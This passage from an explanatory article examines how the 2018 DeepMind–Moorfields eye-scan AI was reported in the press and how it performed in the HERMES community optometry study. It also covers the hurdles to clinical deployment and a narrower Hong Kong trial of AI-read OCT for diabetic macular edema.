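Other coverage went further than the evidence. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence 'did not miss a single urgent case'* made a broader claim than De Fauw and colleagues, who had written only that no urgent patient went to "observation only". That would still be true if the system had called a patient with CNV "routine", but the patient could lose weeks of treatment. ITIJ's *AI breakthrough in detecting eye diseases* attributed the broader claim to the hospital. Axios' *Google-developed AI can read eye scans as well as humans* (2018) opened as if doctors at the hospital were already using the system. The headline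 of the South China Morning Post's *AI algorithm that detects over 50 diseases from an eye scan* described it as "beating human doctors". The system beat six of the eight experts when they worked from scans alone, and three when they also had the notes.

Keane told the BBC the results were "jaw-dropping". He hoped to have the system in clinical use within two to three years, but said this could not happen before "a major real-time trial".

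Two scientists in the Science Media Centre's collection thought the publicity had overstated the work. They were commenting on both the eye study and a head-scan study that *Nature Medicine* published the same day. Derek Hill, a professor of medical imaging at University College London, said the programs were helping with diagnosis and streamlining a workflow, although the press release suggested they made diagnoses automatically. He expected regulators to begin by allowing them to support doctors. Martyn Thomas, a professor of information technology at Gresham College, said the release's first sentence greatly exaggerated the results, though he thought using such software for triage might already benefit patients.

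Keane and Joseph Ledsam, who both co-wrote the 2018 paper, later worked with Liu, Faes and colleagues (2019) on *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*. They searched for studies published between January 2012 and June 2019 that had compared deep learning with clinicians, and their review drew on 82 studies covering 147 groups of patients. Physician's Weekly (2019) summarized the finding as early evidence that the two perform equally well. The Moorfields result was in line with others of its time, but this agreement is less reassuring if the studies share the same weaknesses. In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues examined the design, risk of bias and claims of such studies.

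Concern about the evidence has since extended to products that regulators have already approved. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Study flags evidence gaps in AI eye imaging devices* reports on a review led by Ariel Ong. She and her colleagues called for rigorous, transparent evidence and for data that other researchers can find and reuse. They argued that a lack of transparency can hide biases.

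## Trying it in community optometry practices and bringing it into routine care

The 2018 comparison used old scans from a single hospital. HERMES, a study funded by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research, tested the system on new scans from community optometry practices, where most referrals to UK hospital eye services begin. The study had two parts. The randomized part tested remote review of scans by hospital clinicians and involved no AI. The 2018 system, which the researchers call "Octane", ran alongside it. According to the study plan, *Teleophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the team would record the system's recommendations but not act on them.

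### What remote review achieved

*Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 26 optometry practices to one of two referral routes. At 13 practices, optometrists referred people with suspected macular disease in the usual way. The other 13 sent each person's scan and notes to clinicians at the local hospital, who decided within 48 hours whether the person needed an appointment and how soon. Recruitment ran from July 2021 to March 2023, and the analysis covered 294 people.

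The clearest benefit was in urgent referrals, meaning those to be seen within two weeks. Optometrists working in the usual way made 38, of which 24 (63%) did not need to be urgent. With remote review there were 27, of which one did not need to be urgent. This reduction was well above the 30 percentage points the team had set as its test of success. Referrals of people who did not need the hospital at all fell from 10 of 125 to 2 of 124. A 30-point reduction was impossible here because only 8% of the usual referrals were unnecessary to begin with.

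The full report, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), gives an average wait for a consultation of 53 days with remote review and 89 days without. The team excluded cases delayed by outside factors only from the remote-review group, so the difference may be overstated. They also estimated a net benefit of £992 per patient, based partly on a survey of what the public values in a referral service.

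Remote review is therefore a serious alternative to the AI system. It deals with much of the problem that Keane took to DeepMind, and it needs only a secure link and some of a clinician's time. However, it still relies on the specialists whose time Keane wanted to save.

### Scans the system could not read

The AI part of the study used a larger group of 396 people at 29 practices. Han and colleagues had planned for the system to assess every case in the randomized trial, but it could process scans from only 204 of the 396 people (51.5%).

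Sharma and colleagues give two reasons why participants were left out of the AI analysis. The system supported only two of the makes of scanner that the practices owned, and 30% of the images from those two makes had an unsuitable size or format. If the unsuitable images were spread evenly among the participants, roughly 105 people were left out because of the make of scanner and another 87 because of the image file. Of the 29 practices, 14 supplied 201 of the 204 people in the analysis, and 12 supplied none.

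The share of unreadable scans may be higher in everyday practice, because the study admitted only people with a good-quality scan. The 2018 team had shown that it could retrain the segmentation network for a new scanner with a modest number of labeled scans, but someone has to do that for each make of scanner. Retraining would probably not help with a file in the wrong format. For that, the practice would need to change how it exports its scans or use software to convert them. Sharma and colleagues list technical limitations in the practices and a lack of data on ethnicity among the weaknesses of their study.

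### How accurate it was on the rest

Among the 204 people whose scans it could process, the system correctly identified 163 of the 169 who needed a referral to hospital (a sensitivity of 96.4%) and 7 of the 35 who did not (a specificity of 20.0%). It would have referred the other 28 unnecessarily.

The system recommended referring 191 of the 204 people, and 163 of those 191 (85%) needed it. Of the 13 people it would have kept out of the hospital queue, 6 should have been referred. It was close to useless as a filter, because referring all 204 without looking at any scans would have been right 83% of the time.

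Everyone in the study had a scan that had already made an optometrist suspect retinal disease, so the 35 people who needed no referral were probably harder to clear than people with plainly healthy eyes. The specificity therefore does not mean that the system would refer four in five of an optometrist's ordinary customers. It is also imprecise because it is based on only 35 people, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 37%.

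The system did better at picking out urgent cases, with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 90%. The table compares its results with those of the clinicians, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Who made the decision | People needing no referral who were not referred | Urgent cases marked urgent | Other cases marked urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optometrists, usual referral | 7 of 17 | 14 of 19 | 24 of 117 |
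| Hospital clinicians, remote review | 31 of 33 | 26 of 27 | 1 of 131 |
| The 2018 system | 7 of 35 | 20 of 27 | 17 of 177 |

The rows describe different groups of people, so small differences mean little. The hospital clinicians clearly did best. The system found about the same share of urgent cases as the optometrists and raised proportionally fewer false alarms, its best result in the study. It marked 37 people as urgent, and 20 of them were. Picking 37 people at random would have caught about five urgent cases. A hospital could make some use of this in ordering its queue, as Keane had originally proposed, provided somebody also looked for the seven urgent cases the system missed.

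Sharma and colleagues also compared the system with each group of clinicians on patients from the same arm of the trial. At the practices using the usual route, 8 of the system's 12 urgent recommendations were wrong, as were 10 of the optometrists' 16. At the practices using remote review, the system was wrong in 3 of 12 and the hospital clinicians in none. The system's error rate was 67% in one arm and 25% in the other, but with only 12 recommendations in each, neither figure is strong evidence.

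The clinicians had an advantage, as in part of the 2018 comparison, because they knew the patient's history and preferences while the system had only the scan. The reference standard probably added to this advantage. In 2018 the graders had used everything that happened to the patient afterwards. For HERMES, Han and colleagues planned for experts at Moorfields to set the standard from the scan and a short clinical summary, much the same material as the hospital clinicians had. Readers score better against such a standard if they judge scans as hospital specialists do, even when the specialists are wrong.

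### Right by its own rules

The system had a 5.5% error rate at Moorfields, but in community practices it referred 28 people who didn't need it. Sharma and colleagues think its weaker performance probably reflects the difference between clinical judgment and fixed rules. Under the 2018 rules, for example, anyone with geographic atrophy gets a routine referral. A clinician might leave a patient with the optometrist because the atrophy is long-standing and their sight is stable, or because they don't want to go to hospital. The rules suited patients who were already at Moorfields, where a "routine" label only determined how soon they would be seen, but in a high-street practice the same label means a hospital visit for someone who might not otherwise go.

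To test this explanation, the team re-marked the system against its own referral rules. All 191 of its referrals were correct by that standard, so the rules evidently account for the 28 unnecessary referrals.

The system's accuracy by its own referral rules is only a limited defense of it. Under those rules, 195 of the 204 people needed a referral, compared with 169 by clinical judgment, so a program that referred everybody would have matched them 96% of the time. The system did not refer 13 people, 4 of whom needed a referral even under its own rules. A hospital that adopted the system would also adopt its rules, so patients could still make unnecessary trips when the software applied them correctly.

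The rules explain even less of the system's errors on urgency. Of the 37 people the system marked as urgent, 20 were urgent by clinical judgment and 29 by the system's own rules. The other 8 were unnecessary urgent referrals even by those rules, so a difference in rules can't explain them. The team also marked the clinicians against the system's rules. The optometrists and the system each chose the wrong urgency in 10 of 44 cases. In the remote-review group, the system was wrong in 6 of 64 cases and the hospital clinicians in 1 of 64. The clinicians were not trying to follow the system's rules, yet they seem to have kept to them at least as well as the system did. Chance could account for the gap between 6 and 1, but these results give no sign that the rules were the main reason for the system's errors.

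The system's sensitivity for diagnosis was also higher against the rule-based standard (83%) than against the clinical standard (68%). The team had not planned any of the rule-based analyses in advance, which is another reason to treat them as a possible explanation rather than a second definitive result.

The rules would be easier to rewrite than the networks. Someone could change them so that geographic atrophy alone no longer triggers a referral. The system would then need testing again on new patients, because a change chosen to fit these 204 people would look good when tested on them.

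### From published model to medical device

By 2019 Keane was calling the system a "concept car", a vehicle that a manufacturer builds to show what is possible but doesn't sell. In February 2025, well past the two to three years he had hoped for, he told Jones that the algorithm was "still not in routine use".

Keane told Jones that a published model is experimental code that works on a particular dataset. To use it in patients' care, a team must turn it into a medical device, which means rewriting the code so that every line is reliable and documented. Regulators then want clinical evidence, with studies from different regions, before they clear it for sale in the United States or Europe. Keane said this involves years of work and thousands of pages of paperwork.

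Supporting more scanners adds work, because a developer who claims that the software runs on any OCT machine has to supply evidence for every existing one. Keane conceded that such systems are "quite brittle" and may fail on a different machine. He expected a large company to start with its own scanners and perhaps add others later. That would make commercial sense, but it would leave out many optometry practices, as HERMES shows. Keane knew this from having co-written the HERMES report, which had been in editorial review since September 2023.

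Someone also has to sell and support the product. Keane doubted that a hospital, which exists to treat patients, could also provide customer support for software in another city or take on the legal risk if a patient abroad went blind and sued. The alternatives he listed were to license the technology to a company that makes scanners or health record software, or to start a new company. A small HERMES follow-up study, which recruited 17 patients, illustrates how much support matters. It examined an electronic referral system already running in Manchester. Although the system only had to pass on referrals, Sharma and colleagues found gaps in training, poor communication between practices, hospitals and suppliers, and too little support.

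Someone also has to pay for the AI system, by subscription or per scan. Keane said the NHS would not pay without strong evidence of better health or lower costs. HERMES produced such evidence for remote review by clinicians, but not for the AI system, whose recommendations did not affect patients' care.

The system's own performance was also an obstacle in high-street practices, though Keane's list could leave the impression that only institutions stood in its way. The system could not read half of the participants' scans, and it missed about a quarter of the urgent cases among the rest. *Intervention design for artificial intelligence* (Hogg, Brittain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on macular services that Keane co-wrote, comes close to giving the same impression. It concludes that few of the remaining barriers relate directly to the AI technology, and cites practical matters instead, such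 as getting imaging software to send its output straight into patients' electronic records. This may well hold for a hospital clinic with scanners of a known make and specialists on hand, but it is hard to accept for the 2018 system in high-street practices.

Changes of ownership may have contributed to the delay, though nothing shows that they caused it. In November 2018, three months after the paper came out, DeepMind announced that its health team would move to Google, and it completed the transfer in September 2019. DeepMind had promised Moorfields five years of free use, which a study like HERMES could have triggered, but the HERMES results fall well short of validating the system for referrals from optometrists. Free use would also have settled payment for only one hospital, and only for five years. When Han and colleagues published their plan in 2022, Moorfields was using the algorithm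 only for research.

Cascader, a company launched in 2025 with the scanner manufacturer Topcon, could take on some of the commercial work that Keane thought a hospital could not do. Most of the 2018 system's training scans came from a Topcon machine, so a product for Topcon scanners would be the obvious place to start. Practices with other makes might then have to wait, as Keane had predicted. The HERMES report, published in December 2025, still proposed more research as the next step, including work on how clinicians and AI interact and how to design trials of AI.

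### A narrower system in Hong Kong

A different OCT system has since done well in a randomized trial, on a much narrower task. Hong Kong's screening program for people with diabetes uses fundus photographs to check for eye disease. The photographs can't show swelling directly, so the program refers many people for suspected diabetic macular edema who don't have it. Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema*, tested whether an OCT scan read by AI could prevent these unnecessary referrals.

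The researchers first ran the system on 603 patients at a hospital without letting it influence care. It rejected 7.2% of the 1,200 scans as ungradable and marked 4.4% of the rest as uncertain. Its sensitivity for macular edema was 98.8% and its specificity was 90.7%. They began the randomized trial only after this test, with 276 people whose photographs had suggested the disease.

In the control group, all 139 people were referred automatically, as in normal practice. In the other group, ophthalmologists reviewed the screening report and the AI's report on an OCT scan before deciding whom to refer. They referred 54 of 137 people, according to CU Medicine's *CUHK develops AI-OCT to assist with diabetic macular edema detection*, an announcement from the medical faculty that developed the system. Of those referrals, 13 (24.1%) were unnecessary, compared with 96 (69.1%) in the control group.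 All 41 people with macular edema in the AI group were referred, but that is too few people to rule out an occasional miss.

This is a better result than HERMES found for the 2018 system, but the Hong Kong system had an easier task. It had to detect one disease rather than sort dozens into levels of urgency, it could label a scan uncertain, and an ophthalmologist made the decision. The control group's route was also easy to improve on, because it referred everybody and so had a specificity of zero. The trial can't separate the value of the AI from the value of the scan, because it had no group in which an ophthalmologist saw the OCT images without an AI report. An ophthalmologist working that way might have ruled out just as many people.

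Retina Today pointed out that the referral decisions in the AI group were also hypothetical. For ethical reasons, every patient in the trial saw a specialist, including the 83 whom the ophthalmologists had decided not to refer, so the trial did not measure whether the clinics would have had less work.
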